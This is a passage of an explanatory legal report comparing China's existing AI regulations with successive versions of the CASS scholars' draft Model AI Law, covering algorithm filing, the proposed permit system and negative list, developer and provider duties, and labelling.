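# The CASS Model AI Law and China's existing AI regulations

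## What AI rules does China have, and what is the Model AI Law?

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI through separate rules for recommendation feeds, synthetic media, generative tools such as chatbots and, since September 2025, the labels that AI-generated content must carry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is their main author and enforcer.

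The Model AI Law, or Model Law, is a proposal for the AI statute that China lacks. It has no legal force. A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published version 1.0 in August 2023 and has revised the text several times since.

### Where the AI rules rank

Chinese law is a hierarchy, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, divide it into four tiers. Statutes from the National People's Congress, the legislature, stand at the top. Under them come administrative regulations, which the State Council (roughly, the cabinet) issues. The next tier holds local regulations and departmental rules, meaning binding rules that a ministry or agency makes. Normative documents, which fill in detail where higher law is vague, sit at the bottom. Technical standards work alongside the four tiers. A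 mandatory standard binds everyone it covers, while a company that follows a recommended one can gain a presumption of compliance or favourable evidence in court. (Four of the paper's five authors share their names with drafters of the Model Law's version 3.0, so it is not a detached witness on whether China needs an AI statute. Its account of the tiers is uncontroversial.)

The top two tiers contain little that is specific to AI. The opening article of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its basis, all of which concern networks and data. The Cybersecurity Law has contained a clause on AI since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the clause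 commits the government to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, which is closer to a policy statement than a set of duties for companies. When Wang and colleagues surveyed the field in late 2024, they found no State Council regulation devoted to AI, but they found two that overlap with it, one on network data security and one on protecting minors online, which covers algorithmic addiction.

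Most of China's specific requirements for AI companies are in lower-level rules and standards. The three main departmental rules are the Algorithm Provisions on recommendation algorithms, the Deep Synthesis Provisions on AI-generated or AI-altered media, and the Interim Measures on generative AI services. Standards supply much of the detail. One mandatory standard sets out how to label AI-generated content, and a recommended standard covers the security of generative AI services and gives guidance on filing with the authorities.

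### Three rules in eighteen months

The Algorithm Provisions came first. The CAC issued them on 31 December 2021 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They arose from a political worry about news. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024), the app Toutiao, whose feed an algorithm assembles, threatened the Communist Party's ability to choose which stories reach readers. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" in state media back to a 2017 party backlash against the news apps of Toutiao's owner, ByteDance. Much of the final text reflects that worry. For instance, platforms must manually intervene in lists of trending topics to match government priorities.

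The draft expanded to address other grievances as it moved through the bureaucracy. A magazine article that went viral in 2020 showed how algorithms that dictated food delivery workers' routes and delivery times exploited the workers and put them in danger, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Provisions therefore protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The 2021 crackdown on large technology platforms led to a ban on excessive price discrimination. The Provisions also let users turn off recommendations, delete the tags used to personalise them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

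The Provisions cover more than their title suggests. They apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in China, and DLA Piper's guide lists what the definition includes: generation and synthesis, personalised pushing, ranking and selection, retrieval and filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The list included generation a year before ChatGPT, although Sheehan points out that the term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the Provisions.

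Duties such as telling users about the algorithm and offering an off switch apply to providers in general. The heavier duties, algorithm filing and a security assessment, apply only if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a condition this comparison will call the public-opinion test. Because the test is based on social reach, a dangerous medical or industrial system could fall outside it.

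Algorithm filing is a form of registration that Sheehan and Du (2022) described as one of the earliest experiments by any government in building tools to regulate AI. A company tells the CAC how it trained and deploys an algorithm, names the datasets, and completes a security self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the entry. Companies register each algorithm separately, so some have had to make more than five filings for a single app, Sheehan reports. Wang and colleagues cite an August 2024 tally of 2,579 entries across the CAC's lists, including 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms.

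The Deep Synthesis Provisions applied the same regulatory tools to deepfakes. Face-swap videos had caught the public's attention, and officials began to treat deepfakes as a threat to the information environment at about the time they turned to recommendation feeds. The technology company Tencent coined the term "deep synthesis" and promoted it as a milder name for deepfakes. On 25 November 2022, the CAC and the industry and public security ministries issued the Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023.

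They cover online services that use deep learning, virtual reality or other generative algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Their duties reach further along the supply chain than the label "provider" would imply, since firms that supply technical support, and users, have obligations too. The triggers differ from duty to duty:

- Providers must verify a user's real identity before giving access.
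- Providers must add a conspicuous label where output might confuse or mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that simulates a human writer.
- Providers must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment where the service meets the public-opinion test.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners finalised the Deep Synthesis Provisions. On paper, the Provisions already covered most generative AI, but CAC officials judged them inadequate. Sheehan persuasively attributes this to the limits of labelling, which helps viewers who might mistake a fake video for a real one but does little about false statements from a language model or about a system that people can use for almost anything. The Provisions also applied only to services delivered over the internet.

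On 11 April 2023, the CAC published draft rules that would have required providers to ensure that both training data and output were "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could reliably meet. Scholars and companies argued over the draft in public, and the final version was much less restrictive. Providers no longer have to guarantee accuracy, but they must take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, according to DLA Piper.

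On 10 July 2023, seven bodies signed the final text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. The signatories included the state planning commission and the ministries of education and of science and technology, none of which had signed the two earlier rules. The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in China, including through a programming interface, and DLA Piper warns that "public" is interpreted very widely. Every such provider has duties on training data, content and user protection. The public-opinion test again determines who must file and undergo a security assessment. In practice, public services also go through a separate, more demanding generative AI filing before launch.

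The Algorithm Provisions introduced the registry and the public-opinion test, the Deep Synthesis Provisions added labels, identity checks and duties for technical suppliers, and the Interim Measures added rules on model training. The later rules did not replace the earlier ones. Regulators write a rule for one group of applications and, when it proves inadequate, issue another to fill the gap, a method Sheehan calls "vertical and iterative". The method is fast and builds expertise inside the CAC, but it produces overlapping rules. A popular chatbot that answers questions online can fall within the definitions in all three at once, and Sheehan notes that regulators accept the resulting confusion for companies in order to keep up with the technology.

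China has continued to add rules. In April 2026 it issued rules on AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality, effective 15 July, and the CAC has consulted on further rules for digital avatars. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, presents such quick, targeted responses to concrete problems as the distinguishing feature of China's approach.

### The Model Law and its versions

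In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law. Zhou's group published version 1.0 of the Model Law on 15 August, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* gives the date as 16 August, but two other sources support the 15th: the newsletter AI Safety in China, and Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), which is dated Friday 18 August and places the release "on Tuesday".

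Zhou is deputy director of the office for cyber and information law at the CASS Institute of Law. The draft came from a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation, which he chaired. Neither post gives him a role in the formal legislative process. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), the English edition of version 1.0 on a Stanford University site, labels the text an "unofficial scholars' draft".

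Scholars' proposals sometimes feed directly into legislative work in China, and their influence then shows in the official draft, as DigiChina's *Forum* on the Model Law explains. The *Forum* also gives a counterexample. A government office asked a CASS team to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021. That draft followed an official request, while the explanation that accompanied version 1.0 of the Model Law offers the text only as a reference for legislators.

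Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. Unlike the CAC's rules, it applies to the research, development, provision and use of AI whether or not anyone offers the system to the public online. It defines AI as automated systems with some autonomy that influence a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation, decision-making and the like. It would create a National AI Office to take charge of the field, and a "negative list" of products and services that need a government permit.

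Version 1.1 followed within a month, on 7 September 2023. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) describes it as an update that addresses safety and the distribution of responsibilities.

Version 2.0 appeared on 16 April 2024. The draft is unofficial, but its drafters by then came from 20 academies and universities and one company and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The drafters' summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) lists open-source software and intellectual property among the law's subjects. Zhang Linghan and colleagues from several law schools had released a competing proposal, the Scholars' draft, in March 2024. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) observe in *Regulating AI in China* that both proposals draw on existing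 regulatory trends.

The group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for network and information law. In *智能向善的新解法* ("A new approach to AI for good"), a Legal Daily newspaper report, Yang Xingfang highlights two new features: ethics governance across a technology's whole life cycle and a mechanism for assessing and adjusting policy. A multilingual edition with 30 named authors, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, followed on 28 June. Its summary also lists a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers and support for smaller firms. It explains that the policy assessment would require officials to check whether new and existing legal instruments fit AI as it develops. Version 3.0 appears to be the latest.

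### Why Zhou wants a statute

Zhou set out his reasons in May 2024, in a journal symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"). He lists the three CAC rules, a set of trial measures on ethics review and a local regulation from Shenzhen. He argues that they all rank low in the legal hierarchy, which limits their scope and the regulatory tools they can use. He thinks a statute should clarify the legal boundaries for developing, providing and using AI. It should set general safety measures for all AI, with special regimes for high-risk systems and for the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build.

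He spends only one sentence on the link between rank and weakness, but other sources help explain it. Han Xuzhi, a law professor who contributed to the same symposium, notes that the CAC's rules cover only AI services because its mandate is limited. They don't cover products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. According to DLA Piper, penalties for breaking the CAC's rules are based on broader Chinese laws, whereas version 1.0 of the Model Law would create its own penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue in serious cases.

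This is a good argument for putting AI rules higher in the legal hierarchy, but a weaker one for putting them all in one law, because a State Council regulation would also outrank the CAC's rules, and the legislature can amend existing statutes, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law. Zhou therefore needs another reason for a single statute. He argues that coordination under one designated authority would spare companies duplicate supervision by several agencies. He writes that the new law should carry existing rules forward while adding to them, and should write some of the newer practices in AI governance into statute.

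The dates below are those on which each rule took effect and on which the group released each version.

| Date | Existing rules | Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Algorithm Provisions | |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep Synthesis Provisions | |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures | Version 1.0 |
| 7 September 2023 | | Version 1.1 |
| 16 April 2024 | | Version 2.0 |
| 29 March 2025 | | Version 3.0 |
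| 28 June 2025 | | Version 3.0, multilingual edition |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling Measures | |

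## What would happen to algorithm filing under the Model Law?

Version 1.0 of the Model Law would keep algorithm filing, repeating some of the current rules word for word, and extend it to almost everyone who offers AI to others. It would also require companies to get a permit before developing or offering any product on a government list, which China does not currently require for AI in general. Version 2.0 keeps the permit but exempts smaller services from filing.

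### How filing works today

Under Articles 24 to 26 of the Algorithm Provisions, a company whose recommendation service meets the public-opinion test files after launch. It has ten working days from launch to enter its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public in the CAC's online system. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must then show the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.

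The two later rules rely on the filing procedure in the Algorithm Provisions. Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to file under that procedure, along with the firms that supply them with technical support. Article 17 of the Interim Measures also requires providers that meet the test to file under it. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* ("A preliminary analysis of algorithm filing and security assessment requirements for generative AI services"), treats the algorithm filing and security assessment in Article 17 as the core regulatory requirements for generative products.

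Generative AI filing grew out of the security assessment. Unlike algorithm filing, it must be completed before the service launches. The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which examines the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing for review. Before applying, the company must test its own model. Under TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, it draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse. A product that only calls a model already on the CAC's list goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office.

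Algorithm filing is a larger system than the filing and registration of generative AI services. In August 2025 Economic Daily's *3.1 billion Users Form the World's Largest AI Testing Ground* (2025) reported a CAC figure of more than 490 registered large models. A compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which attributes its numbers to the CAC's registry, lists 796 generative AI services filed nationally by 28 February 2026 and another 481 registered locally. The guide is a commercial product, so its figures deserve less weight than a CAC notice would.

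For a chatbot company, generative AI filing is hard to distinguish from a licence. Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The 2026 rules on AI companions require large providers to complete a security assessment and file it with the provincial CAC before launch. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says this requirement is similar to licensing in practice.

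Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* ("Problems with the filing duty of algorithmic recommendation providers, and how to improve it"), wants the law to treat it as an "administrative fact", roughly an act of record-keeping that does not itself grant or remove rights. He also complains that companies cannot tell how much they have to submit and that the arrangements for publishing it are inadequate. His classification fits a video feed that is already running when its operator files much better than it fits a chatbot, which has to wait for the CAC before it launches.

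### Why a permit needs a higher law

The CAC could not have created the Model Law's permit system by itself. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, statutes and State Council regulations or decisions can create licences, and local legislation can do so within limits. A departmental rule can only set out how to administer a licence that a higher law has already created. The Interim Measures comply with this restriction. Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licence that statutes or administrative regulations call for, but does not create a new one.

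This partly supports Zhou's complaint that the existing rules rank too low to include certain regulatory tools. It also makes the present position slightly awkward, because generative AI filing works much like a licence without being called one. If the legislature passed the Model Law, officials would have explicit authority to refuse a product, and the company could rely on deadlines and written reasons. A State Council regulation could also provide that authority and these protections.

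### Permits under version 1.0

The permit system is in Chapter 3 of version 1.0, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). AI products and services on a "negative list" need a permit, and the rest need only a filing. The term comes from Chinese investment policy, where a negative list sets out the sectors that are closed or need approval and leaves the others open. The analogy is loose, because AI products that are not on the list still require a filing.

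The proposed National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, the office would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow to national security, the public interest, individual rights or economic order if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. The wording closely follows the formula for classifying data in the 2021 Data Security Law, and it fits data better than AI. The main worry with a database is that its data will be stolen or corrupted, but an AI system can also do harm when nobody has attacked or misused it, such as when a medical model gives a wrong diagnosis, and Article 23 leaves out that kind of failure.

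A company would need the permit both before starting research and development and before offering the product. To qualify, it would have to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would need full-time specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, along with systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It would also need technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. Individuals could not apply, but a foreign company apparently could through a Chinese subsidiary headed by a Chinese citizen, since the conditions do not mention ownership.

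The application would go through these steps:

1. The company submits its papers, including a security assessment report, a catalogue of technical documents and a summary of its logs.
2. The Office carries out a preliminary review within ten working days and can ask for missing material. If the company fails to supply it without good reason, the application lapses.
3. If the papers are complete, the Office decides within 45 days of accepting the application. Its head can approve one extension of ten days.
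4. The Office issues a permit that states its duration and scope, or refuses in writing with reasons.

The Administrative Licensing Law normally allows 20 working days for a decision, with a possible extension of ten, unless a statute or regulation sets another period. The drafters would use that exception.

Under Article 29, a company with a permit would have to apply again if it went beyond the permit's scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk. That could be a heavy burden for a company that updates its model every few weeks, because the article does not specify how large the change in risk has to be. The Office could suspend a permit after a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or penalties, and revoke it if the company did not correct the problems.

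Anyone who worked without a permit would have to stop and could face a fine of up to 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue. The penalty clause, Article 63, mistakenly refers to a breach of Article 32, which gives people a right to ask the Office for explanations, instead of Article 24, which bans unlicensed activity.

### Filing for everything else

For products not on the list, the Model Law keeps the 2022 procedure with a few changes. The table compares the filing clauses in the Algorithm Provisions with Articles 44, 45, 49 and 64 of version 1.0.

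| | Algorithm Provisions | Model Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of recommendation services that meet the public-opinion test | Every AI provider off the negative list |
| Deadline | 10 working days after launch | Same |
| Contents | Provider's name, form of service, field, algorithm type, algorithm self-assessment, proposed public text | Adds contact details and the product's name or trademark; asks for a security self-assessment instead |
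| Complete papers | Authority accepts, issues a number and publishes within 30 working days | Same |
| Incomplete papers | Authority refuses and gives reasons within 30 working days | Authority asks for the missing material within 10 working days |
| Filing number | Prominent display, with a link to the public entry | Prominent display, with no link |
| Changes | Update within 10 working days | Same |
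| End of service | Cancel within 20 working days | Same |
| False filing | Revocation, warning and public criticism; in serious cases, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Same |

The change in the first row matters far more than the others. Version 1.0 has no public-opinion test, and it defines a provider very broadly as anyone who supplies AI commercially, offers it to the public even for free, or gives technical support to those who do either. A firm that sells stock-forecasting software to supermarkets has no political reach and does not have to file today, but it would under version 1.0. So would a student who put a free plant-identification app online.

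The contents row shows a smaller change. A company would submit a security self-assessment of its product or service, instead of the algorithm assessment required under the 2022 text. The wording still reflects the old registry, however, because under Article 44 the company would also submit the proposed public content "for the algorithm filing".

Article 64, on false filings, copies Article 33 of the Algorithm Provisions almost exactly, including the size of the fine. Oddly, a provider that filed false papers would lose its filing and be fined at most 100,000 yuan, while one that never filed would come under the Model Law's general penalties, which are far higher. The Chinese text of Article 64 has a second paragraph, missing from the English edition, which lets the authority cancel a filing when a provider closes its service without deregistering. That paragraph cites Article 42, on developers'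 duties, but the duty to deregister is in Article 49. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest that the drafters assembled this part of the text quickly.

Version 1.0 does not explain what would happen to the CAC's existing registry. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart warned that overlapping filing requirements and security assessments could make compliance harder for companies that operate globally. If the old rules stayed in force, a company might have to file twice for the same service.

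### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 change

Version 2.0 requires fewer filings. Zhou described the new arrangement in his contribution to the symposium by Yang and colleagues. Developing or providing AI on the negative list would still require a permit in advance. For AI off the list, a provider would file only once its service reached a certain number of users, and Zhou treats this filing as supervision after the event. Anyone who only developed such AI would not have to file. This exemption changes little, because the filing duty in version 1.0 already applied only to providers. The user threshold is new, and it would mean that the student with the plant app did not have to file.

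Zhou gives no figure for the threshold and does not say how to count users, which could matter a good deal. Economic Daily reported 3.1 billion individual registrations for large-model applications in China, more than twice the country's population, so a threshold based on registered accounts would catch many services that few people regularly use. The rules on AI companions specify two measures. According to Conventus Law, they require a security assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Chinese regulators have therefore begun to use the kind of test that version 2.0 proposed, though for one type of service and for a review before launch.

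A headcount also measures something different from the public-opinion test. A political forum with a few thousand influential readers might meet the present test but fall below the threshold in version 2.0, while a popular photo-editing tool could exceed the threshold without meeting the present test.

Version 3.0 keeps the basic division between permits and filing. Its summary, by Zhou and colleagues, describes a "risk-calibrated licensing and registry regime" built on a negative list. The summary does not mention a user threshold or any deadlines, so it does not establish whether the details of versions 1.0 and 2.0 carry over.

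### Three services under the rules

The drafters have not supplied a negative list, so it is uncertain how the Model Law would treat a particular product. The outcomes below depend on whether the service would be on the list.

The Algorithm Provisions cover a short-video app whose algorithm chooses clips for each viewer. Because the app spreads videos to the public, it would very probably meet the public-opinion test. The operator would therefore file within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, if the app were off the list, the operator would file on the same timetable regardless of whether the app could shape public opinion. Under version 2.0, the operator would file only if the app were above the user threshold. If the app were on the list, both versions would require a permit before work on it began.

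Public chatbots face the strictest treatment today. A company that trained its own model goes through generative AI filing before launch, in addition to filing its algorithm. Version 1.0 would appear to relax this for chatbots that are not on the negative list, because the company could launch and then file within ten working days. However, Article 39 separately requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant national regulations", and officials could use that clause to keep the present review in place. Version 2.0 would add the user threshold, so a small chatbot that is not on the list might not have to file under the Model Law at all. A chatbot on the list would need a permit under either version. The company would still face a review before launch, but with a fixed deadline and published conditions.

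The third case is a model that a company trains and tests in its own laboratory without offering it to anyone. The company currently has no filing to make, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Under versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Model Law, it would still have no filing to make unless the model were on the negative list, in which case it would need permission before starting development. This would be the largest change, since the present filing rules do not apply to a generative model until somebody offers it as a service.

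A negative list would also be hardest to write for foundation models. Officials can list a product by its purpose, such as software that controls a power station, and the developer will know from the first day whether it needs a permit. If officials listed models by what they can do, a developer might not find out until it had finished training. Version 1.0 doesn't resolve this. Article 43 imposes special duties on developers of foundation models, including oversight by a mainly external body, but it doesn't put those models on the negative list.

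### Would the list slow development?

Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, accepted that the drafters meant the list to protect innovation, but thought that if it were long, broad or vague, companies would not know whether it applied to them, and it might still hold back technological progress. She found no details or criteria in the draft that would prevent this. Article 23 does contain criteria, but they are so general that an official could use them to justify listing almost any important system.

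The drafters answer that the list makes regulation more predictable. According to Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation that led the English translation, their explanatory note presents the list as a way to balance development and safety while keeping safety as the bottom line. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that consumers' distrust was limiting the industry's growth and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Zhou Hui wrote in 2024 that AI changes quickly, and that sorting it into several grades of risk without clear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) gives the same reason for the sharp distinction that version 2.0 makes between permits and filing.

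Zhou is probably right that a company can plan more easily around a published list than around vague risk grades. But he assumes in his reply that the list will be short and precise, which Shi doubted. An entry such as "AI with a major effect on public order" would recreate the uncertainty of a risk grade and add a ban on working without permission. The user threshold doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces only the number of filings.

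Article 73 of Version 1.0 would require the Office to publish the first list at least six months before the law took effect, which would give companies time to apply for permits or change their plans. For later revisions, the Office would only have to publish the new list promptly. The draft has no transition period for projects already under way, so a company could spend a year developing an unlisted product, see it added to the list, and have to stop work until it obtained a permit.

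## Which existing duties does the draft take over, and which does it leave in the old rules?

Version 1.0 of the Model Law repeats the general prohibitions in China's existing rules, often in the same words, and applies them to all AI. It adds duties for developers, especially those that build foundation models. It leaves out most of the specific protections for app users and delivery workers, which would stay in the CAC's rules. It creates duties on labels, security assessments and several other subjects, but refers companies to other national rules for the details.

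### What the draft restates

Article 14 of version 1.0 largely copies Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The first item, whose Chinese wording is the same in both, requires companies to uphold socialist core values and bans them from generating certain content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. The item on intellectual property and unfair competition is also the same. The drafters added a phrase about protecting consumers and workers "in accordance with the law" to the existing ban on harming other people's health, reputation or privacy.

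The copied words would apply much more widely in Article 14, which covers anyone who develops, provides or uses AI, than in the Interim Measures, which cover generative services offered to the public. On a literal reading, a laboratory would break Article 14 if its unreleased model produced banned text during a safety test, even though companies use such tests to check whether their filters work.

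The drafters omitted the last item of Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. Transparency reappears in Article 35 of the draft. The draft has no clear equivalent of the accuracy duty, so that duty would remain in the Interim Measures.

Article 37 of the draft requires measures against "harmful biases and discrimination" without listing specific kinds, whereas the Interim Measures name eight that providers must prevent, including discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. Under Article 37, developers must look for bias when they prepare data and when they design and test models, and providers must monitor the service's inputs and outputs. The general wording could cover bias that the Interim Measures don't list, such as bias against poor people, but a company could argue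 that a particular bias was harmless.

Article 61, the general penalty clause, covers only breaches of Articles 34 to 51. It therefore leaves out Article 14, which prohibits banned political content, and Article 33, on safety testing before release. A company with a biased system could be fined up to 4 per cent of revenue in a serious case, while a company whose chatbot generated banned political content would face no fine under this clause. The drafters can hardly have meant to treat subversion more leniently than bias. They may have assumed that the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes would continue to punish banned content. If so, the draft depends on those laws even to enforce a prohibition that it states in full.

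### What the draft widens or adds

The Interim Measures put nearly all their duties on the provider, while the Model Law separates the developer from the provider and makes them share information. Under Article 34, a developer that learns of a security incident must act and alert the providers that use its system. Providers must then respond, inform users and report to the authorities. If the fault arose during development, the developer must warn its other providers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. This is a sensible addition, because dozens of products can run on one model and share its defects.

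The definitions weaken this scheme. The Chinese text of Article 71 defines a developer as someone who engages *only* in research and development. The English edition on DigiChina's site moves the "only", which hides the problem. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider and not a developer, so Article 43's special duties for foundation-model developers would not apply to it, even though such companies are the most important ones for those duties to cover.

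Article 43 would require foundation-model developers to manage security risks, models and data, write fair rules for the companies that build on their models, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They would also have to set up a mainly external body to oversee development and publish a social responsibility report every year. None of the three CAC rules contains this set of duties. The drafters adapted it from Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires large internet platforms to have a mainly external oversight body, fair platform rules and regular social responsibility reports. They did so on the reasonable theory that a company whose model supports many products has similar power over smaller firms.

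Existing rules give users of recommendation services a right to an explanation. Article 36 would extend that right to any AI with a large impact on individuals' rights. Users could ask how a system reached its decision and complain if the explanation was unreasonable, and the developer would have to help the provider answer.

The right belongs to the "AI user", however, defined as a person or organisation that uses AI. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, the bank is the user, and the applicant would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law for an explanation. Version 3.0 has the same definition, as quoted in Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025). Unless the drafters reworded the right itself, it still excludes people in the applicant's position.

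Article 46 of version 1.0 of the draft would also require every provider to carry out an audit at least once every two years. Article 8 of the Algorithm Provisions, as translated by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, sets a duty to "regularly review, evaluate, and verify" algorithms, data and results, but gives no schedule. Under the draft, providers would also have to keep records of their risk assessments for three years.

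### Version 3.0's safe harbour

Under Article 66 of version 1.0, a developer or provider that neglected its duties would have to compensate people harmed by its AI, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Version 3.0 adds a safe harbour for generative AI. In internet law, a safe harbour typically protects a platform from liability for what its users post if it removes infringing material after a complaint. Zhou and colleagues' summary presents the new rule as useful where causation is uncertain or several parties contributed to the result. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), published five days after version 3.0 and almost certainly about it, describes the rule as one on providers' liability for infringement.

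Chinese courts have been reluctant to give AI companies this protection. *人工智能3.0* ("Artificial Intelligence 3.0"), a December 2025 book by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes a case about an AI companion app whose users uploaded a public figure's name and image and trained a character to imitate him. The company argued that it had supplied only the technology and its users had supplied the content. The court rejected this defence because the company had designed the rules and algorithms that encouraged users to build such characters, and had profited from them. Just Security reports a ruling in which the court expected a provider to understand what its service generated in particular settings, and identifies commercial use and modification of an open-source model as reasons for stricter liability.

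A statutory safe harbour could therefore change the law considerably, depending on its conditions, which the summary of version 3.0 does not specify. If a company only had to remove material after a complaint, the owner of the companion app might have won. If the protection excluded companies that organise or encourage infringement, the owner would probably still have lost.

### What stays in the old rules

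The duties in this table have either no counterpart in version 1.0 or only a general one.

| Existing duty | Where it is now | Nearest clause in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Let users switch off recommendations and delete the tags used to profile them | Algorithm Provisions, Article 17 | None |
| Protect dispatched workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set their orders and hours | Algorithm Provisions, Article 20 | Article 14: protect workers "in accordance with the law" |
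| Avoid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits | Algorithm Provisions, Article 21 | Article 8: no "unreasonable differential treatment" |
| Avoid getting minors addicted to online services | Algorithm Provisions, Article 18 | Article 8: consider the needs of minors |
| Check users' real identities | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 9 | None |
| Use lawful training data, respect copyright and consent, and set rules for data annotation | Interim Measures, Articles 7 and 8 | Articles 37 and 43: prevent bias and manage foundation-model data |

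There is good reason to leave some of these duties in the old rules. An off switch makes very little sense for software that reads X-rays, though it suits a news feed, and a general statute with a chapter for each type of service would be unwieldy. But the courier's protection would then stay in a departmental rule, and Zhou gives the low legal rank of such rules as a reason for having a statute.

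Price discrimination is a borderline case. Article 8 is broad enough to cover a hotel app that charges regular customers more, as well as unfair treatment outside shopping. But it is a statement of principle, and Article 61 sets no fine for violating it. A customer or regulator would have a clearer case under Article 21 of the Algorithm Provisions. According to its summary, Version 3.0 contains clauses on end users' rights, which might take over some of the protections in the table.

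Most of the practical guidance on training data is in a standard that ranks below the Interim Measures. Under the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025, generative AI companies should vet their sources, use diverse data and get separate consent for sensitive personal data, according to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*. In a note accompanying its translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Georgetown University research centre CSET interprets the standard as barring developers from using copyrighted works without explicit permission. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

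The Hangzhou Internet Court has taken a more permissive view of copyright. In a case about the character Ultraman, it held that training on a protected work can be fair use if the purpose is not to reproduce the work's original expression and the training does not unreasonably harm the owner, as Zhong Lun explains. The proposal that MLex describes would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models. Version 3.0 seems to use the statute to settle a question that the standard and the courts now answer differently.

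### How labelling rules would fit under Article 35

Article 35 requires providers of deep synthesis services to put prominent marks on synthetic content "in accordance with the relevant national regulations". It doesn't specify what the marks should look like or where they should go. When the drafters published version 1.0, the relevant rules were the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

Those Provisions require a provider to add a technical mark, which does not interfere with use, to everything its service generates or edits. Content that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a realistic virtual scene, also needs a conspicuous label. For less risky content, the provider only has to offer users a labelling tool and tell them they can use it. Nobody may use technical means to remove, alter or hide the labels. The Provisions let each company choose the size, wording and technical format,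 so a platform that received a video from another company's tool had no standard way to find out where it came from.

The Labelling Measures, in force since September 2025, fill that gap. Suppose a company offers a tool that turns written prompts into realistic videos, and a user posts one of its videos on a social platform:

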